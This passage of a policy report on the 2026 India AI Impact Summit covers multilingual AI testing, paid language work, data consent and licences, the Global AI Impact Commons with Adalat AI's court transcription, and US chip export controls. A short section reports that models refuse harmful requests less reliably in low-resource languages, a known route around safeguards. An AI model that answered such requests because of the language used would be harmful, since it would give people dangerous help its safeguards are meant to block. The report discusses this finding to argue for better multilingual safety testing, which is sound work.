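Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the promise on language testing as a massive step forward but worry that it will become a box-checking exercise. Existing tests are weak. The paper cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers also tend to translate English tests, which carries over the concerns of English-speaking countries. A health test from a country with little tuberculosis will have few questions about the disease even after translation, although it may be what Indian patients most need answers about. Bhatia and colleagues want outsiders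 to be able to run evaluations without fear of legal threats, and companies to publish the results of their own evaluations.

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the project of the same name as the first large-scale, community-driven evaluation of language models for India. The partners were Microsoft, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work. They first interviewed civil society groups about what people would ask a chatbot on subjects such as health and farming. Karya's workers, who knew the local languages, then helped write the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgements. Community health workers also told the researchers which terms patients use and how long an answer should be.

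Samiksha began in 2025, so Microsoft's part in it was not a response to the Delhi pledge. Anthropic's clearest contribution was not a response either. On 16 February, three days before the pledge, Anthropic said it had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages. It was also working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests for farming and law, which it planned to make public. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave usage figures of the kind the pledge calls for, reporting that nearly half of the use of its Claude models in India was for computing and mathematical tasks.

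The pledge may therefore have committed some companies to little more than they were already doing, though it could matter more for those that had done less. According to The Asia Group, the usage statistics are due by the 2027 Geneva summit, so a signatory that had published nothing by December 2026 had not yet broken its promise.

### Paying people for language work

In an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt, an analyst at Carnegie India, argues that the debate about inclusion starts too late. Before a dataset exists, people have to speak and write the language, someone has to digitise it, and someone has to choose what to include. If communities have no part in those steps, Bhatt argues, adding a finished dataset to a model's training will not repair the result.

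Bhatt cites ethnographic research in Africa which found that digitised text, taken largely from laws and government documents, felt alien to native speakers. A model trained on such text might answer everyday questions in bureaucratic language. In countries where people associate formal language with colonial rule, this can put them off using the model altogether. Bhatt also fears that if enough people rely on a model with a poor version of their language, that version could displace the original.

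Bhatt proposes local language centres where speakers, teachers and experts continuously document everyday speech, idioms and oral knowledge. People who label and check the data would receive long-term pay, because language work is skilled labour. Workers would also need protection from disturbing material. Bhatt thinks AI developers should help sustain this work, since they need the data to make their products work.

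A government could document several languages for the price of a modest computing programme, even after paying for training, equipment and management. The GPU-hours that Shikoh Gitau wants for Africa each year would cost a little under $2 million at India's subsidised price. At $5 an hour, which is good pay in much of rural India and Africa, the same money would cover the wages for nearly 400,000 hours of language work, or about 190 people working full-time for a year.

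But community work is slow, and models need a lot of text. GPT-4o probably did well in Swahili because the web contains a lot of Swahili, including news and official documents of the kind Bhatt distrusts. For a language with almost no digital text, even a rough collection may be much better than nothing. Scarce paid hours are best used to produce what the web lacks, such as records of everyday speech, local farming terms and tests of whether a model has understood them.

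Bhatt praises Bhasha Daan as an example of community participation, but its contributors are unpaid. This praise is hard to reconcile with the argument that language work deserves wages. Volunteers may be happy to help a free public service, but less so if a company later sells what it built from their recordings.

### Consent, ownership and licences

The best-known dispute of this kind took place in New Zealand. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition but refused to release them openly, because it regarded itself as their guardian on behalf of the community. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on data that included over 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku Media's staff objected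 that nobody had asked Māori people first.

OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so Māori developers can use the model too. But a community may also want to decide whether a machine should speak its language at all and who earns money from it, and access to the finished model doesn't give it a say in either.

Consent raises difficulties even when data collectors ask for it. A volunteer who reads sentences aloud for a translation service may not expect the recording to help train a commercial voice assistant five years later. Withdrawing consent after training achieves little, because an organisation can delete the recording but cannot easily remove its influence from the model's weights. India's 2023 data protection law requires consent for many uses of personal data, but exempts data that people have made public themselves. Consent forms also deal only with individuals, leaving out the wider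 group to which a language belongs.

Providers of open data usually set conditions through licences, and the common ones allow commercial use. The licence for Somide's main set of parallel sentences, for instance, lets anyone, including companies, use the data if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adapted version. If it does not, a company can train a model on the data and keep the model private.

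Some African researchers have responded with licences that set different terms for different users. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal scholars at the University of Pretoria helped to draft, users in developing countries get the data free, while others have to share some of the benefit with the community. This is fairer than giving the same terms to a student in Kampala and a company in California. But a dataset with such conditions is no longer open in the usual sense, and developers who combine dozens of datasets may leave it out. The licence is also hard to enforce, because developers seldom publish a full list of their training data and few language communities can afford a lawsuit abroad.

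Paying people when their data is collected avoids some of these problems, since they get something even if nobody enforces the licence later. Karya also promises its workers a share of the income when it resells a dataset they helped make. Under Gitau's idea, African countries would exchange data for compute, but the person whose voice is in the dataset might get none of the GPU-hours.

### The missing means of sharing private data

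Much of the most useful data cannot go into an open dataset. Recordings of nurses talking to patients in Luganda would be excellent material for a medical assistant, but patients have good reason to refuse to put them on the internet. Martin Tisné of Current AI raised this problem at the summit's session on compute, where he called it "a complete tragedy" that there had been far less innovation in ways of sharing personal data than in compute, according to the transcript published by Digital Watch.

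Tisné thought that engineers had partly solved the technical side, but that private users lacked the safeguards available to companies using AI. He considered governance the harder problem. One proposal is a data trust, in which independent trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. A trust could let a university train a model on patients' recordings, refuse an insurer access to them, and spend any fee on the clinic. Tisné had not seen a trust or similar arrangement grow to the size he wanted, and said that devoting even a fifth as much brainpower to the problem as goes into compute would transform the situation.

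He did not explain why the trusts had stayed small, but money is a likely reason. A GPU supplier can charge by the hour, while a trust has to pay for lawyers, security and meetings with its members before it earns anything. Philanthropists or governments would have to cover those costs for years.

India made a limited start at the summit. The Asia Group reports that the government launched BODH, a platform where developers can test their models on health data while protecting privacy. This is useful because testing a model needs much less data than training one. BODH does not let patients decide who may learn from their records and for what purpose, which is the choice Tisné had in mind.

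### Whether safety training carries over

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making weapons. They do most of this training in English and a few other major languages, and it carries over only partly to others. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests much less reliably in low-resource languages than in English. Developers have since improved their safeguards. In 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and still found somewhat weaker protection outside English.

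The cause resembles that of the accuracy gap. A model may be able to understand and answer requests in a language but have been trained on too few examples in that language of what it should refuse. The opposite failure is also possible: a model that misreads a Hausa speaker's description of a medical emergency may give advice that sounds harmless but is dangerous to follow.

The Delhi pledge on multilingual testing could help here if companies include safety in their tests. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluations to cover usefulness and safety in the setting where people will use the system. Automated grading will not be enough, because the grader is often another language model that may be weak in the same languages. The institutes that ran the 2025 tests had speakers of each language check the results.

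## The Global AI Impact Commons

India launched the Global AI Impact Commons at the summit to help governments that already have suitable data and a working model decide what to do with them. It is a repository of written accounts of AI projects that, according to their backers, have already helped farmers, patients, students or people with court cases. Lokmat Times' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026) reports that it launched with more than 80 accounts from over 30 countries.

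The Commons also aims to direct readers to software and other materials, but it does not supply computing power. A ministry that wants to run a tool it finds there would have to get GPU time elsewhere, perhaps eventually through MAITRI.

The Indian government had wanted something broader. According to Telecom Live's *India keen on global repository of AI use cases, 'AI commons'*, Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, proposed an open-source repository of uses in health, farming and education a few months before the summit, and the repository would come with compute. He also favoured a global funding facility. Of these, only the repository became part of the Commons.

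The working group on economic growth and social good, chaired by India, the Netherlands and Indonesia, produced the Commons. A different group produced the Charter. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* describes the problem as a "pilot-to-scale" gap, in which many AI projects work in a trial but never spread. Poorer countries have similar problems, such as crowded clinics and unreliable harvests, so a solution from one might suit another that has never heard of it.

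### What an entry contains

In the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh explain that every entry in the Commons lists a project's outcomes, partners and impact figures, as well as the technology, money and staff another country would need to repeat it. A ministry could use the entries to compare two projects that used the same technique but got different results.

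The information on resources is probably the most valuable part, because organisations like to publicise their results but seldom mention how many trainers they needed. The common layout makes the impact figures look easier to compare than they are. For example, one court might measure productivity in cases closed per day and another in pages typed per hour.

Mittal and Singh's main example is Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit whose software transcribes court hearings. Fewer than 10% of Indian courtrooms have a skilled stenographer, according to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*. In the others, a typist struggles to keep up or the judge writes the testimony out by hand. With Adalat AI, people speak into a microphone and the text appears on the judge's screen. The software saves the audio, so a typist can correct the transcript later.

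The table arranges what Adalat AI, its partners and the press have made public under the headings of a Commons entry.

| Heading | Adalat AI |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A typed record during the hearing, with less handwriting and dictation for the judge |
| Partners | High courts, state judicial academies, charitable funders |
| Impact measure | Two to three times the judicial productivity, according to Adalat AI |
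| Technology | Microphone, ordinary desktop computer, internet connection, speech models on Indian servers |
| Staff | Trainers, a support team, language experts, typists to correct transcripts |
| Money | Fellowships and corporate charitable foundations paid for the start |

The equipment is cheap, but the system needs considerable human support. ThePrint reports that some judges did not know how to update a web browser, and that one dictated to a computer that was not connected to the internet. Adalat AI's staff trained judges individually and answered their questions in WhatsApp groups for each district. The first transcripts in Malayalam, the main language of Kerala, were full of errors, and the organisation brought in native speakers in several states to deal with regional dialects. A country that budgeted only for microphones and software would probably get a pilot that few judges used.

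In Kerala, the tool went from a pilot to a statewide requirement in nine months. Four trial courts in one district began testing it in February 2025, and the state's High Court then ordered every court in Kerala to use it for witness testimony from 1 November, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). This expansion took an authority that could give orders, so a ministry in another country would need to know which of its own institutions has that power.

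The High Court was also wary. It had issued guidelines on the "responsible and restricted" use of AI that warn that most AI tools make errors, as BOOM's *Can AI comprehend the complexities of Indian courtrooms* points out. Adalat AI's chief legal officer told ThePrint that the software was 95% accurate when sceptical judges tried to confuse it. If that means 95% of words, a 1,000-word statement would contain about 50 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" can reverse what a witness said, so the typist who checks the audio is essential.

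### Does it make judges two or three times as productive?

Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), an account of a meeting about the organisation's work, attributes the productivity figure to randomised controlled trials. It also says the software could shorten cases by 30–50%, an estimate that appears in a profile by the DRK Foundation, a funder of Adalat AI.

A judge could handle twice as many cases only if recording took up half of the working day and the software removed all of it. Handling three times as many would require recording to have taken up two-thirds of the day. Doubling is believable where judges write by hand. ThePrint interviewed a judge in Patna who had no stenographer and whose daily total rose from four cases to eight. A judge who already has a good stenographer would gain much less. The effect on the length of a case is harder to predict, because faster recording doesn't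 prevent delays caused by absent witnesses.

Comparing judges who use the software with judges who don't can be misleading, since keen and efficient judges may adopt it first. In the Andhra Pradesh court that ThePrint visited, only one judge used it. Her courtroom emptied quickly, but she may already have been faster than her colleagues. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which courtrooms get the software.

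The best independent check comes from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* describes a pilot in the state of Odisha that randomly assigned 80 courtrooms to work with or without the software. J-PAL calls the pilot preliminary and gives no results from it. A state-wide trial is to follow, with Adalat AI as a partner. The researchers will count closed cases, adjournments and judgments, and analyse the text of the judgments to see whether their quality changes.

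J-PAL still considers it an open question whether Adalat AI's software strengthens the courts at all, so the productivity figure is best treated as the developer's own claim until results from the larger trial are available. The figure may still rest on sound data, since eighty courtrooms should be enough to detect a doubling of output.

Other Indian court projects are no better documented. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026) found that courts were adopting AI ad hoc, mostly for translation and transcription, through pilots with little public information about suppliers, data handling or how the results were checked. Many courts had no process for assessing impact. Anyone writing a Commons entry about such a pilot would have to rely mostly on what the supplier provided.

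There is better evidence of Adalat AI's reach than of its effect. According to the DRK Foundation's profile, the organisation is in 3,000 courts, had reached 15% of India's courts in 2024, and was on track to reach 50% by the end of 2025. In December 2025 it was in 4,000 courtrooms, about 20% of the district courts, according to NewKerala's *How AI is Fighting India's Court Backlogs* (2025). That is fast growth, but well short of the projected 50%.

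### From Indian courts to African ones

Mittal and Singh consider the project highly replicable in Africa because it needs modest resources and relies on a shared common-law history. Britain spread common law, the English legal tradition, through its empire. Common-law trials depend heavily on spoken testimony, so courts in Ghana and Kenya need much the same kind of record as courts in Kerala. Neha Bhatt reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Adalat AI has expanded to Ghana and started pilots in Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh.

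The Commons did not cause this expansion, since Stanford Law School's account, from four months before the summit, already mentions Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia. The expansion also differs from a foreign court reading about a project and building its own version, because Adalat AI was taking its own product abroad.

Kenyan courts need transcription software. They have no stenographers, and the judiciary has been piloting a transcription system, according to CIO Africa's *Judiciary set to launch AI adoption policy framework*. But a common legal history does not make speech software work in a new language. A model trained on Malayalam testimony would be little use for a witness who speaks Twi in Ghana or Hausa in Nigeria, and Kerala's experience suggests that the first transcripts would be poor. Adalat AI also keeps its systems on Indian servers to meet Indian courts' security requirements. An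 African judiciary with similar requirements would have to pay extra for servers in its own country.

Some African courts may find better examples elsewhere in Africa. In *From Innovation to inclusion*, South Africa's deputy chief justice, Mlambo (2025), told a judicial audience that Tanzania's courts already use AI to transcribe and translate English and various dialects of Swahili. Tanzania's system is therefore an obvious one for Kenya to study. Ghana's judiciary is giving all 445 of its judges and magistrates a different AI assistant, Eskwai Clerk, from a startup with Ghanaian origins, according to Tech Labari's *Kwame AI Releases AI Assistant Eskwai Clerk to Improve Judicial Service*. A chief justice choosing a system would benefit most from a comparison of all three, but the Commons describes projects one at a time, so readers have to compare them themselves.

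### Use and upkeep since the launch

India does not appear to have published a new count since February. In March the National e-Governance Division called the Commons a "dynamic repository", but it gave no figures for additions or readers and did not say who is responsible for updating it. Official descriptions do not mention a budget.

There is also no documented case of one country copying another's project because of an entry in the Commons. The nearest example is monsoon forecasting in India. The Indian government tested and combined several AI models, some of them openly available, and sent the results to millions of farmers by text and voice message. The forecasts anticipated the unusual monsoon of 2025. In October 2026 Michael Kremer, the World Bank's chief economist, said Ethiopia was following India's lead, according to IANS's *India's progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing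 economies* (2026).

IANS does not link Ethiopia's decision to the Commons. Kremer explained that governments have to act where the social benefit is high and the commercial incentive is weak, and that successful projects need people and institutions as well as software. A country copying a project has to supply its own people and institutions, even if the Commons entry describes the original ones.

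Mittal and Singh were worried about upkeep from the start. They think someone has to verify new submissions, update old entries and revise the categories as the technology changes, which requires a permanent institution and stable funding. Without these, they expect the Commons to become an unreliable archive. Entries can go out of date quickly. If an entry on Adalat AI had been written when it served 3,000 courts, that number would soon have been off by a quarter, and the results of the J-PAL trial could change the entry's most important figure.

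They would also like the Commons to include projects that missed their goals, harmed users or closed. This matters to anyone using the entries to decide what to buy. If 50 courts tried transcription software and 40 gave up, a collection that described only the other ten would make the software look like a safe purchase.

A German development programme has shown that an official body can publish its difficulties. BMZ Digital.Global's *Lessons Learned of FAIR Forward* (2026), a guide for people who want to repeat the programme's AI projects, warns that getting administrative data can take much longer than expected. It advises them to agree on timelines, risks and uncertainties with government partners at the start, and to secure strong backing within the organisation. This advice is more useful to a project manager than another success story. But a government that sends a project to an international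 showcase has less reason to disclose what went wrong than a programme writing about its own work.

A footnote to Mittal and Singh's essay discloses that Carnegie India was a knowledge partner to the working group and contributed to the Commons. NewKerala reported that Utkarsh Saxena, Adalat AI's co-founder, also promoted the software around Carnegie's technology summit in December 2025. These ties gave Mittal and Singh an interest in the project's success, which makes their criticisms more credible but is a reason for caution about their praise. They describe the entries as "proof of impact", which is too strong for Adalat AI's entry.

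The Commons also competes with similar collections. *New repository maps over 110 AI startups delivering population-scale impact across India* (2026) describes one released at the same summit, in which IndiaAI and Kalpa Impact profile 110 Indian startups and non-profits. The ITU has promoted its own "AI and Data Commons", which is also meant to help promising projects spread and would include shared datasets and methods as well as knowledge. A developer with limited time may update only one of these collections, or none.

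### A commons or a catalogue?

The word "commons" originally meant land that villagers used together. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

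1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit share the costs.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated offences.
6. Members have a cheap way to settle disputes.
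7. Governments respect the members' right to organise.
8. Larger systems consist of smaller groups, each with its own responsibilities.

Many of these rules exist to prevent overuse, but reading an entry on a website doesn't use it up. Shared knowledge deteriorates when people stop contributing, add false or self-serving material, or leave old material uncorrected. Wikipedia deals with this through rules on sources, volunteers who check changes, and blocks for persistent vandals. Its editors also debate the rules. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The Sharing Shift* treats governance of access and sharing as part of what defines a digital commons.

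By these standards, the Global AI Impact Commons is a catalogue. It has contributors and a standard format, but the official descriptions include no rules on who may submit a project, who checks the claims or how a reader can challenge them. IndiaAI's list of summit outcomes includes a framework document for the Trusted AI Commons (a separate collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems) but none for the Impact Commons. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs calls the Impact Commons a voluntary initiative and a "practical platform", and gives the declaration's endorsers no role in running it.

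A good catalogue would still be worth having, but readers depend entirely on its publisher. Nobody outside the organising group has a clear right or duty to take over the Commons, whereas Wikipedia's editors could copy its text and continue elsewhere if its owners lost interest.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that shared digital resources need public money for their upkeep, because companies otherwise benefit from the work without paying for it. The sum would be small for this repository. If checking an entry took two days, checking 80 of them twice a year would take 320 working days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The checker could record the date of each check and whether a figure came from the developer, a before-and-after comparison or a randomised trial. These records would help funders tell early enough which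 AI projects improve lives, one of the most important questions about such projects according to J-PAL's *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit*. The checker would also need some independence from the Indian government, whose own showcase projects would be among the entries.

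## US export controls on chips and models

A ministry that wants to run a project from the Global AI Impact Commons nationwide will probably need American chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips and most of those in India's GPU pool. US export controls, which require permission to send chips, software or technology to certain countries or users, therefore affect what other countries can buy, pool and lend. The Delhi summit declaration does not mention these controls.

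In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Under the rules in force in December 2026, India and most African countries can buy the chips without a licence, but buyers in Egypt, Brazil and Indonesia generally need one.

### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

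Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. US law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. The law also covers re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. An Indian supplier would need a US licence to send surplus H100s to a data centre in Cairo, even if neither company were American.

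The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. It mainly targeted China, because it thought even small numbers of chips could help the Chinese military and intelligence services. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries it considered risky. By January 2025 it was also worried about large clusters of chips in countries friendly to the United States, because China might obtain the chips or the models trained on them. BIS responded with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion rule.

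### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS divided the world into three groups:

- **Eighteen allies**, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally import advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo**, including China and Russia, along with Macau. The existing strict controls on them stayed in place.
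- **All other countries**, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). India was in this group, and so was most of Africa.

BIS capped each country in the last group at 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. It would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The cap was therefore equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, which the White House rounded to 50,000 when it announced the rule.

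| Limit in the rule | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with full security assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The small-order exception let a buyer import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but the exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer. A government could have its national cap raised by up to 100% if it gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. A data-centre company could apply to become a "validated end user", which involved an intensive review of its security and its ties to embargoed countries.

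Chips imported through the small-order exception or by validated companies did not count towards the national cap. Large American cloud companies could obtain a single validation for data centres around the world if they put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the group of allies. An American cloud company with this validation could have expanded in Mumbai without using any of India's 50,000 chips, while an Indian rival without validation would have had to share them with other buyers.

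### India's pool under the cap

The table compares the cap with India's pool of 38,231 chips and its target of 100,000. In the mixed pool, two-thirds of the present chips are assumed to be H100s and the rest A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992 each. In the last row, all the additional chips are assumed to be B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

| Pool | Total TPP | Share of the national cap |
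|---|---|---|
| 38,231 chips, all H100s | 605 million | 77% |
| 38,231 chips, mixed | 467 million | 59% |
| 100,000 chips, all H100s | 1,583 million | 200% |
| Mixed pool plus 61,769 B200s | 2,691 million | 341% |

The present pool would have fitted under the cap, but the target of 100,000 chips would have exceeded even the doubled cap by about 200 if all of them were H100s. The cap also applied to the whole country, so the public pool would have had to share it with banks, universities and private data centres.

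The exemptions would have helped a lot, though. If each of the ten companies in the pool's first round had used its full small-order allowance for three years, together they could have imported about 51,000 H100s. Adding those to the national cap gives about 101,000, just enough for the target if nobody else in India needed a licence. A large supplier such as Jio Platforms could also have applied for validation, which would have let it import up to 320,000 H100s by 2027. Chips that reached India before the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 didn't count towards the cap either.

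India could probably still have built its pool under the rule, but expanding it would have required an approval or a licence from BIS. A newcomer without political connections would have found that harder to get than Jio or Tata would have.

African research would have needed far fewer chips than the caps allowed. Shikoh Gitau's estimate of the continent's need for training and research is equivalent to about 285 GPUs, a sixth of what one buyer could import each year under the small-order exception. The 12,000 GPUs that Cassava Technologies plans to deploy would have used less than a quarter of one country's cap if they were all H100s. But the small-order exception did not cover sales through distributors, which is how many small buyers get their hardware. A university in Kampala might have needed a licence for 20 chips if it bought them from a local dealer instead of the original exporter.

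### Closed and open weights in the 2025 rule

The AI Diffusion rule was also the first to control the weights of AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train, if the developer kept the weights private. Sending these weights abroad would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Companies based in the eighteen allied countries would be exempt if they protected the weights adequately.

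BIS used training compute as a rough guide to what a model could do. Sarvam AI's allocation from the Indian government, about 18 million GPU-hours, would allow roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, or about a quarter of the threshold. If all 38,000 chips in India's pool were H100s working on one model at the same efficiency, they would reach the threshold in about eleven weeks.

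The rule also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips under US jurisdiction. If an Indian company had used the national pool to train a closed model above the threshold, it could have needed US permission to send the weights to a hospital group in Kenya. It could have avoided that by publishing the weights, because BIS did not control open-weight models. BIS judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, citing translation tools, many of which small companies had built on open weights.

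Developers could also adapt an open-weight model and keep the new version private, as long as the additional training stayed within limits. BIS exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal them. The models that countries would share through MAITRI are meant to be open-source, so the weight controls would hardly have affected the platform.

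The rule added no restrictions on using a model online. A company in Lagos could still have sent questions to an American model and received answers, even though it could not have obtained the weights. In June 2026 the US government interfered with such access too.

### From withdrawal to the November 2026 rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). American companies and several allied governments had complained about the rule's caps.

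The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, the old rule stayed on the books but was not enforced, and companies were unsure which parts still reflected the policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the new rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS formally rescinded the old rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removes the national caps and the controls on model weights. The new rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise it.

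BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to countries under an arms embargo and to other countries on its older lists of security and missile-technology concerns, known as groups D:1 and D:4. It also requires one for a new set of countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips to China or other embargoed countries.

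| Destination | Licence for advanced chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| India | Not generally required |
| Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, South Africa | Not generally required |
| Egypt | Required (group D:4) |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, unless the buyer has an American parent company |
| Embargoed countries, including China, Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Required |

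Egypt co-chaired the working group that produced MAITRI, and Indonesia co-chaired the one that produced the Global AI Impact Commons. Among the countries that could support a smaller version of India's GPU tender, Egypt, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence to import the chips, while South Africa does not. BIS may approve most licence requests, but a supplier bidding for a public contract would have to promise chips before knowing whether it could get them.

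The exception for American companies gives them a further advantage. Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence as long as the exporter reports the shipment, while a Brazilian university needs one. BIS has a reasonable security argument for this, since it can easily investigate a company based in the United States. But the exception still makes American clouds the simplest source of compute in countries that may want an alternative.

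India could lose its exemption. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face new licence requirements or restrictions on their exports to the United States.

### Renting chips across borders

The new rule also covers people who use chips without importing them. A Chinese company can rent H100s in Malaysia over the internet and train a model without a single chip crossing China's border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing such remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

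BIS now requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The limit does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

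US export controls affect the Indian companies that supply the GPU pool. In October, Indian officials were planning to let these suppliers rent idle chips to customers worldwide. Chinese AI companies would have been obvious customers because they are short of advanced chips. An Indian supplier can still rent a few hundred H100s to Chinese companies but would need American permission to rent them thousands. It also has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, which takes time and legal advice.

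Sharing GPU-hours through a platform such as MAITRI would be easier than sharing hardware. An Indian data centre could rent chips to a startup in Nairobi, Cairo or Jakarta without a licence for remote access, because Kenya, Egypt and Indonesia are not under arms embargoes. It could even serve companies in Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo within the limit, which is more than twice Gitau's estimate for all of Africa.

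Larger platforms could exceed the limit because BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A MAITRI portal that only directed users to separate suppliers might avoid this combined count. If it moved jobs automatically among data centres in five countries, BIS might count them together, and one member's Chinese customers could push the whole network over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider using separate machines to serve customers from embargoed countries.

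At the end of November, Nvidia announced that non-American "neocloud" companies, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool confirms each chip's identity and location for BIS audits, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* (2026) describes the requirement as covering some overseas providers, so it may not apply to every supplier in India's pool. The suppliers it covers will run a national computing service on hardware whose location the US government can check. India may accept this as a condition of supply, but the official descriptions of its pool do not mention it.

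### The American AI Exports programme

The US government restricts chip exports to some places and promotes them to others. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to encourage the worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models. Its stated purpose is to strengthen relations with allies and secure "our continued technological dominance". The Commerce Department launched the resulting American AI Exports programme in October 2025.

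Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that the programme promotes "full-stack" packages. A full stack includes chips and data-centre equipment, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or farming. Groups of companies propose packages, and the US government can support the ones it selects with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reported that the Commerce Department wanted a "menu of priority AI export packages" to promote abroad.

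A complete package has advantages for a health ministry with few engineers. One group of suppliers is responsible for making everything work together, and American public finance may reduce the initial cost. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI has no comparable source of money or equipment.

But a package of this kind works against the modular approach that MAITRI favours. If a ministry buys chips, cloud services, a model and a medical application together, after five years its staff will have learned those tools and its patient records will be in the supplier's format. If the model's price then doubles, switching may cost more than paying the higher price. A ministry can limit this risk by insisting on data it can export, standard interfaces and the right to run other models on the same machines. It is more likely to get those terms if it negotiates them before signing.

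Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit declaration, which did not commit it to anything on chips. It also applies its own export rules worldwide, including to chips made in Taiwan and used in India. The Trump administration opposes international authority over AI but has been willing to use American authority to control other countries' access to the technology.

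### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

On 20 February 2026, the day Saurabh Garg presented MAITRI, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The US State Department had launched the group in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not India. Joining brought India closer to the country that controls its supply of chips, at a summit where India was also presenting itself as a voice for countries without chips.

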